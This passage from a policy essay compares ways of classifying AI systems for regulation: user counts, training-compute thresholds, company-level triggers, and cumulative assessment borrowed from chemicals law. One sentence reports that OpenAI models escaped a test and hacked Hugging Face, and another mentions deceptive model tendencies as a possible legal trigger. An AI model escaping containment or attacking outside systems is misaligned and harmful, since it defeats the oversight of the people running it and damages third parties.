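It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that only search users were counted, and that the decision does not appear to separate the chatbot's functions. They compare this with the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its private messages. OpenAI might still have to assess ordinary chat as a "related system" of the search engine. This matters for aggregate harm because Lorente and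 Gardhouse cite a figure of only 46 per cent of queries using search, and the rest include many of the conversations about politics or self-harm that an official would most want to examine.

Suppose a companion chatbot has 60 million EU users and never searches the web. It would stay out of the tier despite having a third more users than the threshold, because it is not a search engine and, unless it publishes what its users write, not a platform either. A user threshold can be applied only after a product has been classified, and a new kind of product may do most of its growing while lawyers decide how to classify it.

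Providers supply their own user counts. PPC Land points out that the Commission publishes these figures without accepting the method behind them. ChatGPT's count was so far from the threshold that the method hardly mattered, but Roblox entered the tier with 46.6 million users, close enough to the threshold that a different counting method could change the result.

### Counting the operations in training

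Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a model with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take 317 years to do this many, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

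The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. A provider in this tier must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Five describe the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data, the computing power used to train it, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on capability tests. The other two concern reach: the number of registered end users, and whether the model has a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. That presumption covers only one criterion, so a model with 10,000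 business users does not enter the upper tier until the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

California and New York set a higher computing threshold. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report with each such model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws and says California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover.

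Neither threshold measures how widely people use a model. Both count the operations used to train it, and that total is the same whether ten people or a billion later use the model. Legislators chose training compute as a sign of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, where a single use could be a disaster. It is only an indirect sign of harm that adds up from small amounts, because capable models tend to attract many users. The two reach criteria in Annex XIII come closer to measuring use, but they apply only when the Commission decides to use them.

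### Most Claude models fell below 10^26

Computing power has also become a less reliable sign of capability. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, in many cases considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research.

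In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov observes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded SB 53's computing threshold. A company becomes a frontier developer under that law if even one of its models exceeds the threshold. California could then require a safety plan from Anthropic as a company, even though most of its new models needed no release report.

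Computing-power thresholds can also miss incidents. By August 2026, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left that incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*).

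Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, the same threshold as in the EU. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believes it trains models more efficiently. The EU's presumption has therefore probably worked better than California's, but only Anthropic knows how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds. Outside estimates of the computing power used in its training runs were typically too high. Because companies keep these figures secret and outsiders misjudge them, a regulator that relies on them needs the power to demand records.

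A lower compute threshold covers more firms. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that 10^25 FLOPs is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the large laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than their smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In October he wrote that a draft federal bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point that any fixed threshold will cover more firms over time, since computing gets cheaper every year. But a legislature can add a condition on company size, as California did with a $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties. A start-up could then exceed the compute threshold without taking on those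 duties.

Both errors can occur at once. Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a fifth each year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. By then, ordinary firms could afford 10^25 operations for models that nobody considers advanced. The law would under-classify the first model and over-classify the others. LawAI, a research institute, uses the term "governance misspecification" for the general problem of a legal rule relying on a proxy that fails. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, but moving it in either direction would reduce one error and increase the other.

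Other technical measures also have flaws. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

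### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the large companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than particular models or uses. Their sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they expected a rule at the frontier to apply to between five and ten American firms.

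Part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is about measurement. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It outperformed larger models in mathematics and coding, and it improved further when it had more time to reason. So did its small version, o1-mini, which almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A threshold on training ignores the computing power a model uses while it answers. It also requires a definition of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the operations spent on generating artificial training data, on failed runs that had to restart, or on a model that keeps learning after release. A legislature could answer each question, but different states would answer differently, so a model could be in the upper tier in one state but not in another.

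They also consider a trigger based on dangerous properties in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. Companies know more than anyone about how their models behave, but a law that imposed duties on whoever found such a property would give them a reason not to look for one.

The rest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument comes closer to aggregate and combination harm. They describe a developer with a highly capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be a serious threat. Dozens of small models working in parallel raise the same problem. A company may also let a rival state steal its methods, which no test of a model would detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which the law supervises as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky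 overnight. A drug usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people and businesses use, and that its maker keeps changing, is more like a bank's product than a drug.

A company trigger would also have been steadier than a compute trigger in Anthropic's case. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that money paid for serving customers rather than research, but the total is so far above $1 billion a year that the trigger would almost certainly still cover the company, however few operations each model took to train.

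Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried that developers will evade regulation by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be easy to notice. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" to this, beyond making society's infrastructure harder to attack and still supervising the leading developers.

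Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion in research spending only partly fits aggregate harm. It would let a regulator look across all of a company's products, including those with too few users to matter alone. But research spending measures how advanced a company is, so a firm that downloads a free model, spends €20 million on an attractive app and gains 80 million users would fall far below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote for the risks of the most advanced systems, and they leave crimes such as identity fraud to the laws that already forbid them.

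### Small and dangerous, large and harmless

Size is a poor guide to how dangerous a service is to its users. A forum with a few thousand members who encourage each other to commit suicide can do terrible harm and will never approach 45 million users. For this reason, the British parliament used the Online Safety Act 2023 to let ministers place small services in Category 1, the law's strictest tier, based on what the services let people do. But the conditions the government set in 2025 all require a large audience, which angered campaigners against suicide forums. Defenders of a size threshold can reply that it need not be the only way into a higher tier. Small services in Britain still have duties about illegal content, and in the EU a hiring tool is high-risk under Annex III even with only fifty customers.

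Wikipedia illustrates the opposite error. Under the British rules, a service falls into Category 1 if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the United Kingdom, or more than 7 million if it also lets them share that content. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, feared that the encyclopedia would qualify, partly because of a tool that helps volunteers find new pages to check. Category 1 services must let users verify their identity and filter out unverified users. This protects people from anonymous abuse on social networks, but the foundation argued that on Wikipedia it could let a vandal with a verified account stop anonymous volunteers from repairing the damage.

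Wikimedia challenged the conditions in the High Court in London and lost in August 2025. Mr Justice Johnson held that ministers had acted lawfully, but warned that his ruling did not give them or Ofcom, the regulator, a "green light" for a regime that would significantly impede Wikipedia's operations. He suggested that ministers might have to change the conditions or exempt Wikipedia if Ofcom placed it in Category 1.

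The EU had put Wikipedia in its own top tier much earlier, in April 2023, when the Commission designated the first very large online platforms. The European Audiovisual Observatory's list of them also includes Facebook and TikTok. Wikimedia brought no comparable challenge in the EU, probably because the duties there are different. The EU first asks a service to assess the risks it creates, so a fairly harmless service can report few risks and do little more. The British rule applies a remedy designed for social networks to every service above the threshold. Regulators can use user counts to decide where to look for aggregate harm, but a high count is a weak reason to impose any particular remedy.

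Scrutiny also costs money. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for ChatGPT's designation, cites estimates of $150 million from the CCIA Research Center, part of a technology trade association, and €260 million a year from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, for a single large platform. The second figure exceeds Wikimedia's annual budget of roughly $200 million, so not every designated service can be paying that much. For ChatGPT, it would be about €1.60 a year for each of the 159.1 million users in the count that led to its designation.

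### Harm spread over many providers

Counting each provider's users separately also misses harm that many providers contribute to. If twelve chatbots each have 40 million monthly users in the EU, all of them stay below the threshold, although their user counts add up to 480 million, with people who use several chatbots counted once for each. The same can happen when thousands of small apps run on one underlying model. None of the apps comes near the threshold, and their users may never have heard of the model.

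Annex XIII partly addresses the problem of the shared model, because the 10,000 business users it refers to are the firms that build such apps. The Commission could designate the model and so regulate the common source of whatever the apps do. This works if the provider keeps a register of its business customers, but developers who release a model for anyone to download have no such register and cannot monitor or correct what others do with their copies.

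Classification is harder still when separate companies run separate models. Suppose each of the twelve chatbots, without anyone intending it, moves 4,000 votes towards the same candidate, who wins by 30,000. Together they move 48,000 votes and decide the election. Even if all twelve were in the top tier and every company assessed its own service honestly, each would correctly report that its effect was far too small to change the result.

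## Assessing all sources together, as chemicals law tries to do

An official could detect the effect of those twelve chatbots only by adding it up across all of them. Supporters of cumulative assessment want regulators to do this whenever a harm has several sources. The regulator would estimate the total harm, decide how much is acceptable, and work out how much each source may contribute. Scholars have proposed this for AI only in outline, but chemicals regulators have done it since the 1990s because people take in many substances at once.

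### Harm that belongs to no one in particular

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argued in *Beyond the individual* (2021) that lawmakers pay too little attention to harm to society as a whole. Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm, according to LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023). Individual harm affects an identifiable person, such as someone wrongly prosecuted because of faulty facial recognition. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group whose members share a trait. Societal harm damages an interest that no individual owns, such as the democratic process or the rule of law. By these definitions, the €20 scam is close to a collective harm, and an election decided by chatbots is a societal harm.

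A defrauded customer can sue, but a voter harmed by a distorted election usually can't, because she can't show that it injured her more than anyone else. Environmental lawyers had the same difficulty with dirty air and rivers, and Smuha borrows three of their solutions. Developers would have to carry out impact assessments open to public comment. Public bodies would gather their own information about AI's effects on society. Citizens would gain rights to information, participation and access to justice without having to prove personal harm. These procedures would help people discover and contest aggregate harm, but they don't settle how much of it each company must prevent.

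The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. Most writers on the subject imagine a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh describes another path, the "gradual accumulation of smaller, seemingly non-existential, AI risks" until they pass critical thresholds. People usually discuss these smaller risks as AI ethics. If Kasirzadeh is right, regulators could correctly judge every one of them tolerable and still allow a catastrophe. The hypothesis is a reason to monitor the total risk, but nobody knows where the thresholds lie, so it doesn't establish the level at which regulators should act.

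Hugo Roger Paz, of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, objects to risk tiers altogether. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), he argues that tiers make sense only if causes and effects are stable. AI systems interact with markets, institutions and users, who all adapt to one another and to the rules. A model that is low-risk alone can become dangerous as part of a longer decision process, and firms may split or rename their products to stay out of a higher tier. The Commission's draft rule on linked AI systems addresses part of this problem. Paz considers finer categories and better data inadequate because regulators would still treat risk as a property of one system. He proposes that they instead map who influences whom, simulate a rule before adopting it, and revise it as people adapt.

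That is a strong claim, and chemicals law is some evidence against it. Chemicals regulators also face harm from combinations, and they have made progress using little more than addition. Their difficulties have come mostly from missing data and divided responsibilities.

### Counting tonnes company by company

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has four tonnage bands for registration, and each adds to the requirements of the band below. The table lists the main additions. A firm can omit some tests with justification.

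| Tonnes a year for each registrant | Main additions |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | No registration |
| 1 to 10 | Basic properties and short tests, such as skin irritation and toxicity to water fleas |
| 10 to 100 | A chemical safety assessment, a 28-day animal study and screening for effects on reproduction |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day animal study and a study of harm to unborn offspring |
| 1,000 or more | Tests on a second species and a fuller study of reproduction |

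A substance moves up a tier without proof that it has done harm, an advantage that a user threshold shares. But REACH counts the tonnes of each manufacturer or importer separately. If twelve importers each bring in 0.9 tonnes of a substance, Europe receives 10.8 tonnes and none of them has to register it. A single importer of 10.8 tonnes would have to register it and prepare a chemical safety assessment. The twelve may even be subsidiaries of one group, because the threshold applies to each legal entity.

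Authorities can still restrict a dangerous substance, and a restriction applies to any quantity unless it sets a limit. But they need evidence to justify a restriction, and registrations, one of their main sources, provide the least information where many small suppliers share a market.

Companies must also report honestly and on time when their tonnage grows. Two campaign groups, the European Environmental Bureau and the Health and Environment Alliance, raised this in a letter to the Commission in June 2026 (EEB and HEAL, 2026). They cited a report by the EU's chemicals agency, which found that companies had not updated 54 per cent of active registrations since 2021 and 16 per cent for a decade. Some of those files may still be accurate, but the failure is clearer for imports. Inspectors from 29 countries found in 2,603 checks that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the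 required registration, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for environment ministers.

The US Toxic Substances Control Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) review a chemical again when its use changes. The agency does this by issuing a Significant New Use Rule, which describes uses it has not yet reviewed. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before beginning one of these uses and may not start until the agency has assessed the risk. In deciding what counts as a significant new use, the EPA considers the projected volume and any changes in the type, amount and duration of human exposure. Some rules therefore set a maximum volume, and a company that wants to exceed it must notify the agency first, even if the chemical and its purpose stay the same.

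By contrast, the AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems ends only when their design changes significantly. A rule modeled on the EPA's Significant New Use Rules could treat a tenfold increase in users as a new use. Regulators would have to write it before that increase happened, because the EPA can't declare a use "new" when companies are already engaged in it. The EPA also writes these rules for particular substances and generally looks at each company's own plans, so a rule can reveal growth in one product without revealing the combined total from many products.

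### Adding up the doses

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider two kinds of combined exposure before it sets a legal limit for a pesticide on food. Aggregate exposure is a person's exposure to one pesticide from all sources, such as food, drinking water and treatments used at home. Cumulative exposure is exposure to several substances that do damage through the same biological mechanism. An insecticide on apples may be within its limit while a child also swallows related insecticides on pears, in tap water and from a treated carpet, and the EPA must take all of these into account.

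To add different substances, toxicologists divide each exposure by the dose they consider safe. The sum is called the hazard index:

hazard index = (exposure to A ÷ safe dose of A) + (exposure to B ÷ safe dose of B) + …

Suppose a child takes in 4 micrograms a day of a substance whose safe dose is 10, 20 micrograms of one whose safe dose is 50, and 0.2 micrograms of one whose safe dose is 0.5. Each exposure is 0.4 of the safe dose, so an official who checks the substances one at a time would approve all three. The hazard index, which is the sum of these fractions, is 1.2, above the limit of 1. The child won't necessarily fall ill, because safe doses include a safety margin, but the margin is smaller than the law is meant to provide. Removing any one of the substances would lower the index to 0.8, so the official can't use the index to decide which of the three manufacturers should reduce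 its output.

It also assumes that doses too small to have a visible effect alone still add up. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp tested this assumption in *Something from "Nothing"* (2002) with eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They applied the chemicals to yeast that has a human oestrogen receptor and changes colour when a chemical activates it.

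The researchers tested each chemical alone to find the highest concentration with no detectable effect and the concentration that produced 1 per cent of the maximum effect. They then mixed all eight in proportion to their potency, so that no single chemical dominated, and kept each below both concentrations. The mixture had a substantial effect.

They also compared methods of predicting the result. If eight chemicals each produce 1 per cent of the maximum effect, adding the effects gives 8 per cent, and treating them as independent causes gives 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7 per cent. Both methods clearly underestimated the yeast's response. Concentration addition, which treats the eight chemicals as eight doses of the same one, worked. The predictions differ because effects can grow faster than doses. On an invented but plausible dose-response curve, where doubling a small dose roughly quadruples its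 effect, eight doses that would each produce 1 per cent alone produce about 39 per cent together.

Yeast differs greatly from the human body, and all eight chemicals acted on the same receptor. *Including a Mixture Allocation Factor in the REACH Revision is Crucial* (Backhaus, Scholze and colleagues, 2025) cites a later animal experiment in which a mixture of 15 phthalates and pesticides caused undescended testicles and malformed penises. Every dose was well below the level at which that chemical alone had shown harm, and the chemicals worked through different mechanisms. Substances can also strengthen or weaken one another's effects, but experimenters found a relevant departure from simple models in only about 5 per cent of mixture studies. Kortenkamp, who worked on the yeast experiment, is among the paper's authors, but the method has much broader support. The World Health Organization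 and the European Food Safety Authority recommend concentration addition as the starting point for assessing mixtures.

Critics reply that mixtures pose a negligible risk as long as every substance stays below its own limit, partly because toxicologists build generous safety margins into the limits. Backhaus and colleagues answer that those margins barely cover the uncertainty about a single chemical and were not designed for mixtures. They cite a study of chemicals that may lower sperm quality, which found combined exposures 5 to 100 times the acceptable total.

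### Six phthalates in one cup

The EPA has recently tried cumulative assessment on phthalates, which make plastics softer and more durable. Some of them reduce testosterone in male fetuses and can permanently damage the reproductive system. The EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis* (2025) assesses six phthalates with this effect together and leaves out a seventh, DIDP, which does not have it.

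The agency used the fall in testosterone in fetal rats as its common measure, because researchers had tested all six phthalates for it in similar experiments. It calculated each phthalate's potency relative to one of them, dibutyl phthalate (DBP), and converted every exposure into the equivalent amount of DBP. It estimated background exposure using urine samples from a national health survey, and could then add that to a person's exposure from a particular job or product.

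To judge the total, the agency divides a reference dose from the animal studies by the combined exposure. The result, the margin of exposure, should be at least 30. The agency explains this with a "risk cup" that is full at a margin of 30. At a margin of 120, the cup is a quarter full (30 ÷ 120).

The result depended heavily on which health effect the EPA chose. Its scientific advisers suggested adding a second effect, such as liver damage, harm to the developing brain or effects on female reproduction. The agency declined because the data on some phthalates were thin and much of the liver damage seen in animals might not occur in people. A Canadian assessment had covered the same six phthalates and ten others. The American assessment therefore covers one kind of harm, from only some of the substances that cause it.

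Because the EPA had begun a separate review of each phthalate, the law required it to decide on each one individually and use the combined analysis only as supporting evidence. The EPA published its conclusions on five of them on 31 December 2025. It found unreasonable risks to workers from all five, mainly through inhalation during spraying and manufacturing, and risks to aquatic life from four. It found no unreasonable risk to consumers or the general population from the uses it assessed.

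Those uses did not include food, food packaging, cosmetics or medical devices, which other agencies regulate. Phthalates from these sources still appear in urine and add to total exposure, so the EPA could measure the total but regulate only some of its sources under this law. The Commission similarly divided responsibility when it left AI-driven manipulation to the Digital Services Act.

The combined analysis did not lead to broader findings overall. For four of the five phthalates, the final evaluation identified fewer uses that put workers at risk than the draft had, according to *EPA to Regulate Uses of Five Phthalates* (2026), a notice from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. Between the draft and the final version, the EPA revised its estimates with human data on skin absorption and better workplace measurements. The agency's planned rules are aimed at workplaces and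 the environment, according to Borst's *EPA to boost worker — not consumer — protections for phthalates* (2026).

Courts may review those rules strictly. On 15 September 2026 a federal appeals court struck down the EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. The judges held that the agency must support such decisions with substantial evidence, a stricter standard than the one for most American regulations, as Bergeson (2026) explains in *The East Fork Decision*. That case involved a single chemical, and a cumulative finding would give opponents more to challenge because it needs more steps, each with its own assumptions.

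### A shortcut for unknown mixtures

The phthalate method requires data on every substance in the group, and those data don't exist for most real mixtures. Backhaus and colleagues note that unidentified chemicals may cause more than 90 per cent of the toxic effects found in samples of water, blood and tissue. Without data on those chemicals, a manufacturer can't calculate the total to which its product contributes.

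The mixture assessment factor, also called the mixture allocation factor, avoids this problem by leaving room for exposure to other substances. Under REACH, a company divides the expected exposure to its substance by the safe level, and the result may be as high as 1. With a factor of 5, it could be no higher than 1/5. The table shows four invented substances that all meet the current limit of 1.

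| Substance | Share of its safe level now | Share with a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The makers of A and B would have to reduce exposure, for instance by cutting emissions, while the makers of C and D would not have to change anything. No company would need to know what the others sell, and the authorities would not have to study each mixture. But the method is imprecise: a factor of 5 is stricter than necessary here, since it brings the total well below 1, yet it would fail for a mixture of ten substances at 0.2 each. Proposals range from 5 to 100, and Backhaus and colleagues suggest starting with 5 and reviewing the number as data improve.

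Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, opposes a general factor. Cefic's *Action 6* (2025) argues that many substances would become "unsafe on paper" without posing a real danger, and that companies would have to redo their risk assessments, reformulate products or withdraw them. It cites a study Cefic commissioned of chemicals in surface water. About 10 per cent of samples showed a possible risk from combined exposure, and existing assessments of single substances would have detected about half of these. In the other half, a few substances usually accounted for most of the risk, and other laws already covered most of those substances. Cefic prefers targeted laws on factory emissions, waste water and workplaces.

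This is a serious objection to applying the same factor to every substance. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because by the same figures about one sample in twenty had a possible risk that single-substance assessment missed. The study also covered only monitored chemicals. Cefic itself told the Commission, in a consultation on REACH, that the data supported a targeted factor for environmental assessments, though not yet for human health. The Commission later considered limiting the factor to high-volume substances, according to EEB's *Too little, too late*. That would reduce the burden on industry, but a few tonnes of a very potent substance can add more to the combined risk than thousands of tonnes of a weak one.

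The Commission officially proposed the factor in its chemicals strategy of October 2020, but it is still not law. Four member states supported it in December 2024, and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University sent the Commission an appeal on behalf of 250 scientists (Rudén, 2025, *European Researchers Urge Introduction of the Mixture Assessment Factor (MAF) in REACH*). In September 2025 the board that checks the quality of Commission proposals rejected a first version of the REACH revision. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told members of the European Parliament that there would be no revision (National Law Review, 2026, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*). She argued that companies needed legal certainty. The industry was struggling with energy prices and foreign competition at the time.

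The Commission can still amend the law's technical annexes through a committee procedure. Lorusso (2026), in *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, considers this a possible way to introduce the factor, and notes that the Commission's environment department publicised the scientists' proposal in August. The department's article, *Researchers call for greater consideration of chemical mixtures* (European Commission, 2026), says no major changes to REACH are expected in the near future. Six years after the strategy, most EU assessments of industrial chemicals still consider one substance at a time.

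### How CFCs went from safe to banned

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) show that governments can act on harm from aggregate use much faster than this. Chemists developed them as refrigerants in 1928 to replace toxic or flammable gases. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

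Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974, 46 years after CFCs were invented. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1985 British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. CFCs moved from the safest class to a controlled one because of the combined effect of all emissions, although they were no more poisonous to their users than before.

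The treaty limits the total by measuring all the substances in a common unit. Officials multiply the tonnes of each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.8 for CFC-113, and add up the results. A country that uses 100 tonnes of each has a total of 180. It must keep that total below its limit but can choose which uses to give up first.

The limits were easy to tighten. In 1987, industrial countries agreed only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. But Article 2(9) lets the parties adjust the limits for any substance already covered by the treaty, based on scientific assessments that they commission at least every four years. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrial countries that vote. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without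 national ratification. The parties used this procedure in 1990 to require a complete phase-out by 2000, and again in 1992 to bring the date forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

Adding a substance that the treaty does not cover requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments used an amendment in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The AI Act similarly distinguishes between adding a use to Annex III and adding an area. However, the Montreal Protocol's scientific panels report on the condition of the ozone layer, so the parties can compare the total damage with the limits. The Commission had no comparable measure of total harm when it first reviewed Annex III.

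CFCs were also an unusually favourable case. A few dozen companies made them, substitutes soon became available, and scientists could measure the damage from the ground and from satellites. By contrast, someone can build an AI application in an afternoon, and it may leave no measurable trace.

### AI has no common dose

Some of this experience applies directly to AI. A lawmaker who sets a user threshold can avoid the REACH gap by counting users across all the services that run on one model or belong to one company. A regulator can also require notice before a product grows beyond the scale at which anyone has assessed it.

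Adding up harms is harder, because every cumulative method above needs a common unit. Phthalates have DBP equivalents, and the ozone treaty has weighted tonnes. Backhaus and colleagues also point to climate policy, where officials convert all greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. Nobody has established how many conversations with one chatbot have the same effect on a voter as one conversation with another, or how many have no effect. Two chatbots can also push voters in opposite directions, so that their effects partly cancel out. And a company can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a chemical's potency stays the same from year to year. Fraud has a natural unit, the euro, but losses measure harm that has already happened, not how much use of a voice-cloning tool is safe.

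A laboratory can use a urine sample to measure a person's total exposure to a phthalate without knowing which products it came from. AI also lacks an equivalent of this test, and the records of what people read and hear from AI are scattered among competing companies. Smuha's proposal for independent public monitoring would address this gap, and regulators would probably need such monitoring before they could attempt any of the rest.

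Just as the EPA chose a single effect, an AI regulator could start more modestly with one well-defined failure, such as encouraging a user to self-harm. It could test every popular chatbot on the same set of conversations, multiply each one's failure rate by the number of such conversations it holds, and add the results, much as Mengesha and colleagues did in a rough estimate for the United States. Suppose twelve chatbots each hold a million of these conversations a month and fail in one of every 1,000. Together they fail 12,000 times a month. To keep the total to 3,000, the regulator could allow each company 250 failures a month, or one in 4,000 conversations.

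The calculation is simple, but the figure of 3,000 would lack the kind of scientific basis that a safe dose has. Toxicologists can often identify an exposure at which they expect no harm, whereas each of these failures could be fatal. Someone would have to decide openly how many failures are acceptable, or require every company to reduce them as far as it can.

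## Leaving the tier alone and acting on the harm

The first three views all change what the law demands of the company that makes an AI system. Supporters of the fourth would leave the system's tier alone, because the person who misuses a general tool is usually not its maker. Someone who clones a grandson's voice to steal from his grandmother commits fraud whatever tier the software is in. A heavier tier would burden a film studio that uses the same software for dubbing, and it would not stop a criminal who downloads a free copy. On this view, the law should punish the fraudster, compensate the victim and strengthen defences against such fraud.

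### Defences close to the victim

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known version of this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). One of their examples is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The attacker searches social media for personal details, chooses targets, emails them and uses the stolen passwords. An AI model can help with many of these tasks, most of which look innocent on their own. When a model is asked to draft a persuasive email, it has no information that shows whether the email is for marketing or for phishing, so its developer must either block many honest requests or let dishonest ones through.

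Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where an attack reaches its target. Against phishing, these are email filters, browsers that block fake websites, secure operating systems and staff training. Engineers developed them against human criminals, and they work no matter who or what wrote the email. This helps when many tools contribute to one harm, because a filter can stop messages from twelve chatbots as well as from one, and nobody has to calculate each chatbot's share of the harm.

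Liability can follow the same logic. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a fraudulent transfer that may be the bank, but sometimes it is the company that made the tool used in the fraud. If a voice-cloning company can easily check that a speaker has consented, requiring it to do so may prevent more fraud per euro than anything a bank can do. Narayanan and Kapoor leave some room for this, since they accept safeguards in models to slow down casual attackers and support transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems.

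In their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a restriction needs an unusually strong justification if it rests on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, falls on companies that are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They mainly have in mind limits on which models companies may release, which are much harsher than a higher tier. A tier based on aggregate harm would still burden toolmakers for what their users do. But if officials had already measured the total harm, the restriction would no longer rest on a prediction, and the objection would be somewhat weaker.

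Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that calling a whole domain, such as insurance or hiring, "high-risk" is a category error, because tasks can differ more within a domain than between domains. An insurer may use AI to refuse a claim or just to read scanned forms. The AI Act's filter exempts many minor tools, but it does not let providers argue that a system does more good than harm. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider likely benefits before it adds a use to the high-risk list, but after that, the benefits of a particular system do not affect its tier.

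### What a needless tier costs

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the high-risk requirements would cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The larger expense is the quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing and record-keeping that high-risk providers must have. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, and of maintaining it at about €71,400 a year.

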